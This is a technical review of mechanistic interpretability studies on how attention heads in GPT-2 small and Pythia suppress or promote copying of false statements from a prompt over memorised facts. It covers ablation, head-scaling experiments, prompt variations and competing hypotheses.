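The two kinds of head also seem to rely on different signals. McDougall and colleagues edited the input to the later heads, changing only the part that represents "John" as a prediction. This hardly affected most backup heads, so they must react to something else that the copying heads write. The edit affected the suppression heads more, but the part representing "John" didn't fully explain their behaviour either.

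L9H6 and L9H9 also copy "Google" on conflict prompts. If a researcher removed them, L10H7 and L11H10 would probably suppress "Google" less. The logit for "Google" would then fall by less than the copying heads had added, so those heads would look less important than they are. The suppression heads' measured contribution would also shrink, even though the researcher hadn't changed them directly.

Removing one suppression head can cause a similar error. If L10H7 is missing, "Google" remains a strong prediction and L11H10 has more to suppress. Removing L11H10 can't affect L10H7, because L10H7 comes first.

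McDougall and colleagues found evidence of this response in ordinary text. They blocked L10H7's output from reaching later components but kept its direct effect on the prediction. L11H10 could then suppress tokens that L10H7 had already suppressed, and the loss rose. When they let L11H10 receive L10H7's output again, the loss rose only about half as much. To their surprise, the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions barely changed, so this evidence is weaker than the change in loss suggests.

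Removing L10H7 alone would therefore probably understate its effect on conflict prompts. Ortu and colleagues avoided this problem by removing both heads, although the last two MLPs and the remaining heads in layer 11 could still have compensated.

Self-repair also complicates automated searches for important components. Such a search typically removes one component after another and keeps those whose removal hurts performance. A backup head may do little until another head is missing, so the search can miss it. On the indirect object task, a search for components that support the right answer will also leave out L10H7, because the head works against that answer.

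### What takes the place of a removed head

For a single token, the choice between zero and mean ablation may matter little. Suppose L10H7 lowers "Google" by 1.1 points on a conflict prompt, and its average output over ordinary text lowers "Google" by 0.1. Zero ablation then raises "Google" by 1.1 points, and mean ablation raises it by 1.0. But zero ablation also removes the rest of the head's average output, which mean ablation keeps.

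The choice of texts for the average can matter more. Suppose a researcher averages the head's output over conflict prompts that are all about companies. The head lowers a different company's name in each prompt, so the average lowers many company names a little, possibly including "Apple". Mean ablation would keep that shared part and remove only what is specific to "Google". The head would look less important than it would with an average over ordinary text.

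The studies of copying removed heads in different ways. Doan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with zeros. Feucht and colleagues replaced them with averages over 1,024 random documents, at every position in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues used averages over 10,000 samples of training text and replaced the outputs only at the last position.

Şahin and colleagues removed heads only at the last position because induction heads need the tags that previous-token heads write earlier in the prompt. Removing a previous-token head at every position also removes its tags, so copying fails and the head looks like an induction head. Removing it only at the last position leaves the earlier tags in place. Feucht and colleagues were less likely to make this mistake because they had already selected their heads by transplanting outputs at a single position.

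Zero ablation may have inflated some of the losses that Doan and colleagues measured. When they removed more induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B, the model began to produce broken output on the labelling tasks, so some of its errors may have come from general damage rather than the loss of copying. Qwen2.5-7B declined more smoothly in the same experiment.

A different replacement for L10H7 and L11H10 might also make the fall from 4.13% to 0.65% larger or smaller, since zero and mean ablation agree less well in GPT-2 than in newer models, at least for individual units. A rise instead of a fall would be more surprising, because the logit lens also shows both heads favouring "Apple" over "Google".

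Doan and colleagues acknowledge that setting a component to zero may oversimplify what it does, and suggest scaling its activity by degrees instead.

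## Strengthening heads when the prompt states a falsehood

Removing L10H7 and L11H10 from GPT-2 small could make only a few hundred answers false, because the intact model gave so few true ones. Strengthening heads can change many more answers. In 2023, Yu and colleagues strengthened heads in Pythia-1.4B and tested it on their prompts about capital cities.

### Capital cities in Pythia-1.4B

The researchers paired every country with every wrong capital to make 62,992 prompts, and had the model reply to each in a full sentence. They counted a reply as memorized if it contained the true capital ("Warsaw") and as copied if it contained the prompt's city ("London"). Without intervention, 43% of the replies were memorized and 26% were copied, so about 31% contained neither city.

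The model was more likely to give a country's real capital if the country's name appears often in the Pile, the public collection of text used to train the Pythia models. It was also less likely to copy a false capital whose name is common in the Pile, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir.

Yu and colleagues searched for heads using 200 prompts, 100 that the model had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from context. They scaled each candidate head on these prompts and kept the one that changed the most answers in the intended direction. Out of 384 heads, they selected L15H7 as the memory head and L19H14 as the in-context head. The identity of the in-context head is less certain because the paper also labels it 19.12 and 19.4. In another sample, the researchers found a second memory head, L11H11, with a similar effect.

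Campregher and colleagues suspected that Yu and colleagues (2023) had scaled a head's whole row of attention weights, and in effect this seems to be right. Yu and colleagues write that they scaled the head's value vectors and mention no restriction to particular positions. Scaling all the value vectors by α multiplies the head's output by α, just as scaling the whole row of attention weights would.

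The largest effect came from a negative α, which reverses a head instead of weakening it. With L15H7 reversed, copied answers rose from 26% to 86% and memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. Yu and colleagues give the factor as −0.7 in the main text and −1.5 in an appendix. Strengthening the same head raised memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. Strengthening the in-context head raised copied answers by about 12 points and lowered memorized answers by about 20.

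This asymmetry comes partly from the size of the changes. The appendix gives the strengthening factor for L15H7 as 1.5, which adds half of the head's normal output. A factor of −0.7 removes the normal output and adds 70% of its negative, a change more than three times as large. But the researchers tuned each factor for the best result, so a larger positive one presumably didn't help. They suggest that attention heads alone may not be enough to bring back a memorized answer, because earlier work located facts mainly in the MLPs.

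The wording of the replies suggests another explanation, that reversing L15H7 makes the model repeat the prompt's sentence. Before the intervention, 7,961 replies began with the prompt's phrase "The capital of", followed by the country and "is". With L15H7 reversed, 57,440 did. About 52,800 of those (92%) went on to give the prompt's city, and they make up nearly all of the copied answers. In one example, the model originally replied that Antigua and Barbuda is its own capital. After the change, it repeated the prompt's false sentence, which names Tirana.

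Reversing a head that suppresses copying makes it promote copying, which would affect how a reply begins, and a model that copies the opening of the false sentence is likely to copy the city too. There is no obvious way for a head that only recalls capitals to affect the opening. Yu and colleagues similarly proposed that turning the head down makes the model rely more on the prompt and copy it, but they did not test this. If this explanation is right, "memory head" is a misleading name for L15H7. Reversing a head could also have side effects that its normal output doesn't reveal, so a test at α = 0 would be more informative.

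Reversing L15H7 also removed the effect of word frequency, so the model copied common and rare capitals about equally often. Strengthening the in-context head did not remove this effect, and it barely increased copying when the false capital was common.

The effect did not carry over to other kinds of fact. Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and factors to CounterFact prompts whose second sentence paraphrases the first, for example with "created" in place of "developed". Memorized and copied answers both became less common, and invalid answers became more common. They suggest this is because L15H7 mainly handles geography, while CounterFact covers many subjects. They didn't retune the factors, however, so either an overly specialised head or a factor unsuited to the new prompts could explain the result.

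Campregher and colleagues write that factual answers in the 2023 study never exceeded 20%, and they cite this as a sign that the heads have little capacity for selective suppression. On the full set of prompts, however, the share was 43% before any intervention and 50% after L15H7 was strengthened. The 20% may refer to the 100 tuning prompts, all of which the model had first answered from context, so the share of factual answers started at zero. If a fifth of all such prompts switched to the factual answer, the share in the full set would rise by about 5 points, close to the observed 7. On this reading, the 20% is a limit on the share of copied answers the head could reverse, not on the total share of factual answers.

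### Multiplying two attention weights by five

In 2024, Ortu and colleagues made a narrower change and got a much larger effect. In two GPT-2 small heads, L10H7 and L11H10, they multiplied only the attention weight from the last position to the attribute position, where "Google" stands. For a 21-token prompt, this changes two of the model's 33,264 attention weights. They tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 produced the most true answers, raising their share from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, multiplying one weight in each of three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) by 5 raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

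The heads' measured contributions give a rough idea of why this works. L10H7 normally adds −1.13 to the logit for "Google" and L11H10 adds −1.05, a total of −2.18. If all of this comes from the attribute position, multiplying both weights by α changes the logit by

(α − 1) × (−2.18)

At α = 5 this is −8.72, which divides the odds of "Google" relative to an unaffected token by about 6,100. "Apple" can then overtake "Google" wherever its logit was lower by less than 8.72, even if that logit doesn't change.

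This estimate leaves out self-repair between the two heads. McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10 suppresses a token less once L10H7 has suppressed it. If strengthening L10H7 halved L11H10's attention to "Google", L11H10 would contribute 5 × −0.525, or about −2.6, instead of −5.25, and the total change would shrink from −8.7 to about −6.1. The estimate also leaves out the MLPs in the last two layers, which can respond to the change too.

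The estimate also treats the final rescaling of the residual stream as fixed, but strengthening a head makes its part of the stream larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. The heads write whole vectors, so they also change the logits of "Apple" and other words. The contributions are averages over 10,000 prompts, and on a prompt where a head hardly attends to "Google", it will do little even at five times its normal strength.

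Ortu and colleagues offered three possible reasons why they succeeded where the 2023 study had struggled. Their prompts covered more topics, which let them pick fewer and more specialised heads; they framed the prompts differently; and they changed the attention weights more selectively. They also used a larger factor and more than one head. Because the models differed too, we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered.

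### The full curve

Campregher and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment in 2025 with the same prompts, changing the same two weights. The table lists their counts next to the changes the rough estimate predicts for "Google".

| α | Estimated change in the logit for "Google" | True answers in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.2 | 65 |
| 1 | 0 | 412 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | −8.7 | 5,032 |
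| 10 | −19.6 | 5,274 |
| 100 | −215.8 | 70 |

Setting the two weights to zero left 65 true answers, which matches the 0.65% that Ortu and colleagues reported for removing the heads. Either they removed the heads this way, or nearly all of the heads' influence on these prompts comes from the attribute position. The second would support the estimate's main assumption.

The best factor was 10 in the replication and 5 in the original. Campregher and colleagues don't consider this important, since the two factors' counts of true answers differ by only 242. By the estimate, going from 5 to 10 lowers "Google" by another 10.9 points, yet the model gives hardly any more true answers. So either some word besides "Google" must also rank above "Apple" on most of the remaining prompts, or the stronger intervention must lose about as many true answers as it gains.

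The model gives about as few true answers at α = 100 as at α = 0, but for a different reason. At α = 0, which removes the heads' attention to "Google", it nearly always copies the false answer. At α = 100, it mostly gives neither answer, which Campregher and colleagues attribute to the model becoming unstable.

The rescaling step helps to explain why. Let v be the vector that the two heads normally write after reading the attribute position, and x the whole residual stream at the end of the network. If no later component reacted, strengthening would turn x into

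x + (α − 1)v

At α = 100, v is added another 99 times. The model then rescales the result to a standard size, which leaves mostly the direction of v and little of x, so the next word depends mainly on which tokens v raises. At normal strength, v is a small correction that lowers "Google". It also slightly raises some unrelated words, which makes little difference at that strength, but at 100 times the strength those words can become the most likely predictions. L11H10 and the last MLPs also receive a stream dominated by L10H7's output, which is unlike their inputs during training.

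A less extreme factor, such as 5, still takes any attention weight above 0.2 past the usual limit of 1. Both heads attend mainly to the attribute position, so α = 5 probably does this on many prompts. At α = 2, only weights above 0.5 pass the limit, and true answers still more than triple, from 412 to 1,377. This increase, together with the fall to 65 at α = 0, is better evidence about the heads' ordinary role than the more striking 50%.

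### Random heads as a control

To check whether any large change to GPT-2 small would disturb its preference for copying, Campregher and colleagues scaled randomly chosen heads from the same layers and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. With scaling factors up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the false answer. Above 10, it sometimes gave neither the false answer nor the true one, as it did when they scaled L10H7 and L11H10.

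This rules out the possibility that multiplying just any two attention weights produces true answers. It also suggests that much of the damage at α = 100 comes from the size of the factor rather than anything special about the two heads.

The control has two other weaknesses. A random head may attend very little to "Google", and multiplying a weight of 0.01 by 5 still gives only 0.05. L10H7 and L11H10 start with much larger weights, so the same factor changes their output far more. A head that attends strongly to "Google" may be a copying head, such as L10H0 or L10H10. Strengthening it would make "Google" more likely, but the model already gives that answer in about 96% of prompts, so the count would barely change.

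A stricter control would add a random vector of the same length as the one L10H7 and L11H10 add at α = 5. If true answers remained rare, the effect of strengthening the heads would have to depend on the direction in which they write, not just on the size of the change.

### Different sentence structures

The heads might depend on the word-for-word repetition in the standard prompts. To test this, Campregher and colleagues rewrote the prompts with three patterns:

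- Normal: the subject, the relation and the answer, as in the iPhone prompt.
- Consider: "Consider" and the subject, then a new sentence that begins with "It".
- People know: "Many people know" and the subject, then a new sentence that begins with "It".

They paired every pattern for the false statement with every pattern for the sentence to complete, and scaled the same two weights in GPT-2 small. Each cell gives the number of true answers out of 10,000 prompts.

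| False statement | Sentence to complete | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| Normal | Consider | 87 | 603 | 2,209 | 6,175 | 3,924 | 13 |
| Normal | People know | 98 | 749 | 2,640 | 6,066 | 3,474 | 5 |
| Consider | Normal | 506 | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| Consider | Consider | 6 | 45 | 267 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |
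| Consider | People know | 19 | 259 | 1,279 | 5,636 | 4,794 | 12 |
| People know | Normal | 451 | 1,928 | 4,465 | 6,988 | 3,817 | 2 |
| People know | Consider | 79 | 761 | 2,452 | 6,126 | 3,264 | 3 |
| People know | People know | 2 | 10 | 82 | 2,990 | 3,297 | 15 |

In all nine combinations, true answers increase at every step from α = 0 to α = 5, so the effect doesn't depend on one sentence pattern.

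The size of the effect depends on whether the two sentences share a structure. When they do, the best results range from 3,297 to 5,274 true answers, and the best strengthening factor is 10. When the structures differ, the best results range from 5,636 to 7,651, and the best factor is 5. Campregher and colleagues suggest that a change of structure makes it less clear that the model should copy, so less strengthening is needed to overcome the copying.

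The figures at normal strength support this. When both sentences use the "People know" pattern, the model gives only 10 true answers, compared with 412 for the "Normal" pattern. The exact repetition is longer with "People know", which gives copying heads more to match. Changing only the false statement from "People know" to "Normal" raises the count from 10 to 749.

The two highest results both come from prompts that end with a normal sentence. In these prompts the subject directly precedes the relation, whereas in the other patterns the model has to identify what "It" refers to. This extra step could make the fact harder to recall, but the table can't show whether it does, because it doesn't include how often GPT-2 small completes the rewritten sentences correctly when the prompt contains no falsehood.

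The GPT-2 results from changing the prompt's structure also make it less likely that prompt structure explains the weak 2023 result. The capital-city prompts follow the false statement with a question, so they don't repeat its structure. Judging by the GPT-2 results, this should have made strengthening more effective, though the two sets of results come from different heads in different models.

Strengthening the heads may work across sentence patterns but not across topics. Dotsinski and colleagues found in 2025 that it is ineffective in domains that make up little of the dataset. Common topics dominate the average, so these failures may not show in an overall figure of 50%.

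### Strengthening some heads and weakening others

Wiegman and colleagues (2025) found that, in GPT-2, strengthening several of the heads that favour the true answer together can increase accuracy by more than the separate gains would suggest. Weakening the copying heads at the same time increased accuracy further.

The heads can show a synergy in the number of true answers without reinforcing each other, because an answer changes only when one logit overtakes another. For example, "Google" might lead "Apple" by 6 points. By the rough estimate, strengthening L10H7 alone to α = 5 lowers "Google" by 4.5 points, and strengthening L11H10 alone lowers it by 4.2, so neither changes the answer. The two effects add up to 8.7 points, so strengthening both heads changes the answer to "Apple".

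The heads could interfere with each other and still produce a synergy. If L11H10 attends less to "Google" because L10H7 has already suppressed it, the combined effect might be 6.1 points instead of 8.7, which is still enough to close a gap of 6. Testing whether the heads reinforce each other requires comparing the changes in the logits instead of counting answers.

Weakening the copying heads L9H6 and L9H9 also narrows the same gap, because they raise "Google" before L10H7 and L11H10 act. But L10H7 and L11H10 respond to predicted copies, so with less copying they should attend less to "Google", and multiplying their smaller attention weights by 5 then takes fewer points off. Suppose that weakening the copying heads lowers "Google" by 3 points and also cuts the extra suppression from 8.7 points to 7. The total is 10 points, which is more than either intervention achieves alone but less than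 the 11.7 points from adding their separate effects.

The downside of a combined intervention could also depend on which copying heads one chooses. L10H0 and L10H10 are in the same layer as L10H7, so changing them can't affect L10H7.

These gains fit the copy-regulation hypothesis that Wiegman and colleagues proposed, but they fit the two suppression hypotheses equally well.

### More true answers without more recall

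Strengthening a head can make the model answer "Apple" more often just by lowering the score for "Google", without improving its recall of who developed the iPhone. Better recall would also raise the score for "Apple" relative to unrelated words. Ortu and colleagues and Campregher and colleagues don't compare "Apple" with unrelated words for the strengthened heads. They report how often the model gives each answer, which can't distinguish better recall from a lower score for "Google".

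If strengthening the two heads only stops the model from answering "Google", the model should answer roughly as it would have without the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranks the true answer first in 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts when the false statement is absent. The best result from strengthening the heads is almost the same, at 5,274.

This is what we would expect from suppression. If the heads promoted recall, strengthening them could also have produced true answers on many prompts that the model normally gets wrong, raising the total well above 5,179. But the match may be partly a coincidence. The two totals don't show that the model succeeds on the same prompts in both cases. Strengthening produced as many as 7,651 true answers on prompts with other sentence structures, so the model's score on the original sentences without a false statement isn't a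 fixed ceiling. Those prompts mention the subject differently, and when the subject contains the answer, the model can copy it from there.

Pythia-6.9B doesn't show the same match. Without a false statement, it ranks the true answer first in 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts. With the false statement and three heads strengthened, it does so in only about 50%. Most of the prompts it still gets wrong must therefore be ones it gets right without the false statement. On those prompts, the three heads may not lower "Google" enough, or strengthening them may also lower "Apple" or raise other words.

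## Changing the prompt: true statements, hints, questions and subjects

Unlike a false statement, a true one can distinguish selective suppression from general copy suppression. In 2025, Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false answer with the true one in the 10,000 prompts for each model and strengthening the same heads in the same way as before. The iPhone prompt now named Apple as the developer, and the model only had to repeat "Apple".

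### Strengthening the heads after a true statement

Both models got steadily worse at repeating the truth as α increased, and the decline began before α = 5. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on fewer than 90% of the prompts at α = 5 and on fewer than 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at α = 10.

When the prompts contain false statements, raising α from 1 to 10 in the same two GPT-2 heads increases the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274, but the same change makes the model less accurate when the statements are true.

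Of the five hypotheses, only general copy suppression clearly predicted the fall.

When Pythia-6.9B failed to give the true answer, it mostly gave "the" or "also". Both words fit the grammar, as in "The official language of Australia is also". We would expect this if the heads lowered the score of one word and left the rest of the prediction largely intact. If the intervention had broken the model, it would more likely have produced words that don't fit.

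Campregher and colleagues ran a control with random heads, but only on false statements. In it, GPT-2 small mostly kept copying the stated answer at factors up to 10. Random heads should disturb a true answer even less, because memory supports it as well as copying. The fall in GPT-2 is therefore unlikely to come from multiplying attention weights as such. They did not run this control on Pythia.

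### Facts the models didn't know

Whether a selective head lowers an answer depends on which facts the model has learned, so a fault that Dotsinski and colleagues found in the dataset matters. In 4,821 of GPT-2's 10,000 prompts, the true answer isn't the model's top prediction even without the false statement.

A selective head might treat some of those answers as false and lower them. If "below 70%" means slightly below, GPT-2 small missed the true answer on just over 3,000 prompts at α = 10, and all of those could be among the 4,821. The GPT-2 result alone therefore doesn't rule out selective suppression. This explanation may apply to few of the prompts, though, since a model that ranks "the" above "Apple" doesn't necessarily treat "Apple" as false.

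Pythia-6.9B mostly avoids this problem because only 863 of its prompts fail the same check. It missed the true answer on more than 3,000 prompts at α = 10, so at least 2,137 of those involved facts that it ranks first unaided. Pythia's result is therefore the stronger of the two on selectivity, although it concerns heads L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 rather than L10H7.

The fault matters less for the experiments with false statements. On the 6,098 prompts that passed Dotsinski and colleagues' filter, strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 to α = 5 raised the number of true answers from 304 (5%) to 2,722 (45%). Ortu and colleagues reported a similar increase for the unfiltered prompts.

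### Subjects that contain the answer

When the subject contains the answer, as "Honda Aviator" does, a model can answer correctly by copying from it. Campregher and colleagues found the true answer inside the subject in 6,229 of GPT-2's prompts (62.3%) and in 2,855 of Pythia's. They called these prompts "hinted" and repeated the experiment with false statements separately on the hinted and unhinted prompts.

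At α = 10, GPT-2 small gave about 4,420 true answers on prompts with a hint (71% of them) and about 870 on prompts without one (23%). So it could have copied roughly five out of six of these true answers from the subject.

On the prompts without a hint, the model gave neither answer 45% of the time and still copied the falsehood 32% of the time. It therefore avoided the false answer on about two-thirds of these prompts, but when it did, it gave the true answer only a third of the time. Suppression predicts a large gap of this kind between prompts with and without a hint.

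Missing knowledge could explain part of the gap. A recall head can't promote a fact that the model never stored, and GPT-2 small may have stored fewer of the facts needed for the prompts without hints. One could test this by repeating the comparison using only prompts that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent.

The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B. On its prompts without a hint, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher and colleagues read this as a sign that Pythia relies more on factual recall. But the heads could produce this result by lowering the false answer, without promoting recall, because a model that has learned more facts is more likely to rank the true answer second.

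The two models' prompts also differ in how many contain hints. Campregher and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were chosen so that each model could complete them correctly, and a small model succeeds more often when the subject contains the answer. GPT-2's prompts often fail that requirement, but a looser one on the model's answers could have had a similar effect.

### Asking a question instead

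Dotsinski and colleagues removed the word-for-word repetition. Their version of the iPhone prompt keeps the false statement and then asks "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They used T5, a language model from Google, to write the questions, and kept those that GPT-2 small answers correctly without the false statement. They also dropped prompts on which the model gave neither of the two answers, which left 4,329 prompts.

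GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 49.8% of these prompts before any intervention, compared with 5.0% of the prompts with the repeated sentence. Rewording the prompt therefore had about as large an effect as multiplying the two attention weights by five, although the two sets contain different prompts. Much of the model's preference for "Google" on the standard prompts must come from the repetition itself.

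Strengthening the two heads on the question prompts had a lopsided effect:

| Answer to the question | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% true answers at α = 5, but that figure excludes prompts on which the model gave neither the true nor the false answer. The model gave the true answer on 64% of all 4,329 prompts. False answers fell by 1,996, while true answers rose by only 593.

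GPT-2 small gets every one of these questions right without the false statement, so missing knowledge can't explain the 1,403 other answers. This makes the result better evidence than the hint test, and Dotsinski and colleagues count it in favour of suppression and against recall. But it also shows that a strengthened head does more than cancel the false statement, since cancelling it would have brought back the right answers. L10H7 tends to lower words closely related to the one it attends to, so at five times its normal strength it may lower other company names along with "Google". Another possibility is that the true answer has more competitors after "Answer:" than after "was developed by", because many words can follow "Answer:".

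The question format also helps distinguish Campregher and colleagues' version of general copy suppression, which is limited to induction, from McDougall and colleagues' broader one. The question prompt ends with a colon, and the only earlier colon, after "Redefine", is followed by the first token of "iPhone". An induction head that matches the current token would therefore copy "iPhone", not "Google". Many of the 2,171 false answers must come from some other kind of copying, perhaps by the concept heads that copy whole words by meaning. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 still eliminated nearly all of the false answers, which favours the broader version.

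When the prompt was a question, Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer a higher average logit than the false one, the opposite of its order on the standard prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues also report that the question format lowered the final logits by about 20% in GPT-2 small but by less than 10% in Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that larger models are better at extracting a prompt's meaning and less prone to blind repetition. The gap between the two answers' logits is better evidence for this than the size of the logits, because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

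### The words that introduce the statement

Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the opening "Redefine" with five other words or phrases and counted GPT-2 small's answers on the 6,098 filtered prompts, with the two heads at normal strength and at α = 5. The odds are true answers divided by false ones, and the last column shows how many times larger they became.

| Opening | True, α = 1 | False, α = 1 | True, α = 5 | False, α = 5 | Increase in odds |
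|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 304 | 5,794 | 2,722 | 3,177 | 16 times |
| Assess | 388 | 5,688 | 2,843 | 2,945 | 14 times |
| Fact Check | 206 | 5,861 | 1,883 | 3,980 | 13 times |
| Review | 116 | 5,986 | 1,824 | 4,093 | 23 times |
| Validate | 380 | 5,676 | 2,888 | 2,870 | 15 times |
| Verify | 259 | 5,818 | 2,487 | 3,332 | 17 times |

The counts for "Review" at α = 1 add up to 6,102, four more than the number of prompts, so at least one count is slightly wrong.

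Strengthening the heads multiplies the odds of a true answer by a similar factor for five of the six openings, which suggests that its effectiveness depends less on the opening than Dotsinski and colleagues conclude. The exception is "Review", which had the fewest true answers at the start. Dotsinski and colleagues base their conclusion on the percentage of true answers, which ranges from about 2% to 6% across openings before the intervention and from 31% to 50% afterwards. This range widens because a given change in the logits flips more answers when the two candidates are nearly level.

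Strengthening the heads also increased the odds by a factor of about 16 in the question format, the same as for "Redefine", even though the model gave almost equal numbers of true and false answers beforehand. The prompt seems to determine how likely GPT-2 small is to copy initially, and strengthening the heads changes the odds by a similar factor whatever their starting value.

Dotsinski and colleagues' explanation for the differences between openings is less convincing. They say that "Assess" and "Validate" imply doubt about the statement, while "Review" and "Fact Check" often open the titles of articles that found evidence for a claim. But "Verify" implies as much doubt as "Validate", and it produced fewer true answers than "Redefine". Articles labelled "Fact Check" also often report that a claim is false.

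Campregher and colleagues tried nine other openings, including "This is true", "Repeat" and "Pretend the following is true". The main heads in GPT-2 small favoured the same answer with every opening, with limited variation in strength. Telling the model that a statement is true therefore doesn't change which answer the heads favour. This is evidence against the idea that the heads respond to how the prompt presents a statement. It is less relevant to selective suppression, because "Google" conflicts with what the model has stored about the iPhone whatever the opening.

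### Results by subject area

To see whether the topic matters, Dotsinski and colleagues sorted GPT-2's original 10,000 prompts into 26 categories with a classifier from Nvidia. "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics" together contain more than half of the prompts, and three categories are empty.

At α = 5, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three categories: the two largest and "Internet and Telecom". In the other categories, GPT-2 small still mostly copied the falsehood. The well-known increase in true answers to about 50% therefore applies better to prompts about cars and computers than to prompts about topics such as law or entertainment.

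Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that different topics activate different heads, and they did find that the heads with the largest contributions differ slightly in the less common categories. But the categories also differ in how often the subject contains the answer, and the hint test shows how much that matters. Nearly all the prompts in the two largest categories ask which company makes a product, and most of those products carry the company's name. Prompts about entertainment often ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, which the subject doesn't contain.

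The same two heads could produce these results even if they lowered the false answer equally in both kinds of prompt. Suppose they always lower its logit by 6 points. If a hint puts the true answer 5 points behind, the true answer wins. Without the hint, the true answer might be 8 points behind and the best filler word 7, so the false answer would stay on top. Comparing the change in the false answer's logit between categories would show whether the heads themselves behave differently. Campregher and colleagues' measurements suggest that both explanations are partly right, since the main GPT-2 heads varied in strength with the type of answer but never switched which answer they favored.

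Dotsinski and colleagues also tried MQuAKE, a dataset for testing fact editing in language models, which has more prompts about entertainment, sport and government. GPT-2 small completed only about 500 of its 8,346 statements correctly, and further filtering left 228 prompts. Strengthening helped most in "Computers and Electronics", where the counts went from 2 true and 7 false answers to 8 true and 1 false. In "People and Society", false answers increased, which a suppressing head shouldn't cause. Each category has so few prompts, though, that a handful of answers can determine the direction of the result.

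### The case for copy regulation

Two teams studied the same GPT-2 heads and reached conclusions that look incompatible. Wiegman and colleagues concluded that the heads promote copying when the copied information is true, while Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening the heads makes the model repeat true statements less often. Both papers appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) in 2025, and they share an author, Maria Heuss of the University of Amsterdam.

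Whether they are depends on what Wiegman and colleagues mean in their abstract by "rewarding the copying of factual information". They may mean copying from the subject of a conflict prompt. If the prompt contains the false claim that Toyota makes the Honda Aviator, copying "Honda" gives the true answer. Strengthening the heads' attention to "Toyota" makes the model less likely to output "Toyota", so it copies "Honda" more often. The model then copies less false information and more true information, although the heads have only suppressed one word. A general suppressor can therefore look like a copy regulator on most of GPT-2's prompts.

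If the phrase refers to copying from a true statement, part of the disagreement could come from the measure. Wiegman and colleagues used softmax-normalised logits, which are in effect probabilities, as well as the raw logits that Ortu and colleagues had used. A head can lower a word's logit and still raise its probability, so it can appear to penalise the word by one measure and reward it by the other. Suppose there are only three words, and the rest of the model gives "Apple" a logit of 12, "the" 11 and "Microsoft" 10. "Apple" then has a probability of about 67%. If the head lowers the logit of "Apple" by 0.5 and the other two by 1.5 each, the probability of "Apple" rises to about 84%.

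That can't explain the prompts on which Campregher and colleagues' models stopped giving the true answer. The answer changes only when another word becomes more likely than "Apple", so on those prompts the intervention must have lowered the probability of "Apple" relative to that of at least one other word.

However, their measure is also limited, because counting answers to these prompts can reveal losses but hardly any gains. At α = 5, the losses came from somewhat more than a tenth of GPT-2's prompts. On the rest, the probability of the true answer could have risen, fallen or stayed the same without affecting the count. If the heads raised that probability on most prompts and lowered it on a minority, the average probability might rise while the count fell.

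General copy suppression still has better support, because the weights of L10H7 lower the score of nearly every word it attends to, and the head mostly does the same on ordinary text. The strongest evidence for copy regulation would be a direct measurement of L10H7 or L11H10 raising the score of a true word it had just read in the prompt. Without that measurement, copy regulation is supported only by an outcome that suppression can also produce.

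### What a strengthened head can show

One objection to the test with true statements is that a head at ten times its normal strength shows what it can write, not how it normally responds to truth. The objection is right about the size of the effect, but the arithmetic of the intervention limits how far it applies to the direction. Let j be the attribute position and i the last position. What a head adds to the logit of token t from position j is

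cₜ = α · Aᵢⱼ · (xⱼVO · Uₜ) / s

Here Uₜ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token t, and s is the amount by which the model rescales the stream at the end. Since α, Aᵢⱼ and s are all positive, only the term in brackets can make the contribution negative. That term doesn't depend on α, because xⱼ belongs to an earlier position and nothing that happens at the last position can change it.

This holds for L11H10 as well as L10H7. Strengthening L10H7 changes the query that L11H10 computes at the last position, and therefore how much L11H10 attends to the stated answer, but an attention weight can't become negative. So if either head directly lowers "Apple" at α = 10, it also lowers "Apple" at α = 1, by a smaller amount.

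It could do so indirectly, if later components respond to the unusually large output by lowering "Apple" or raising "the". In GPT-2 small, few components come after the two heads. In Pythia-6.9B, ten whole layers follow L21H8, the last of the three strengthened heads, which leaves far more room for indirect effects. Pythia's heads may therefore have acted through later layers, though the model had learned most of the facts in its prompts. GPT-2's heads act more directly, but the model hadn't learned many of the facts.

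McDougall and colleagues observed L10H7 suppressing copies at its ordinary strength, but they didn't compare how strongly it suppresses true and false copies of the same word.

The heads may lower true copies less than false ones. With two heads at α = 5, about 55% of the false answers on Dotsinski and colleagues' "Redefine" prompts survived. On Campregher and colleagues' true prompts, the share of true answers at the same strength was below 90% but apparently still above 70%. True copies survived more often, perhaps because memory supports them and gives them a larger lead, or because the heads lower them less. Counting answers can't separate these explanations.

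### A matched test at normal strength

Testing for partial selectivity requires measuring the heads at α = 1 on true and false statements that are otherwise alike. The same word should appear in both, because a head may lower "Google" more than "Apple" for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Two products are enough for a balanced set:

| Subject | States "Apple" | States "Google" |
|---|---|---|
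| iPhone | True | False |
| Chromecast | False | True |

Each company and each product appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. Averaging over the four prompts cancels any effect specific to one name. A full test would use hundreds of such sets, all with single-token answers, no hints in the subject, and facts that the model ranks first without the statement.

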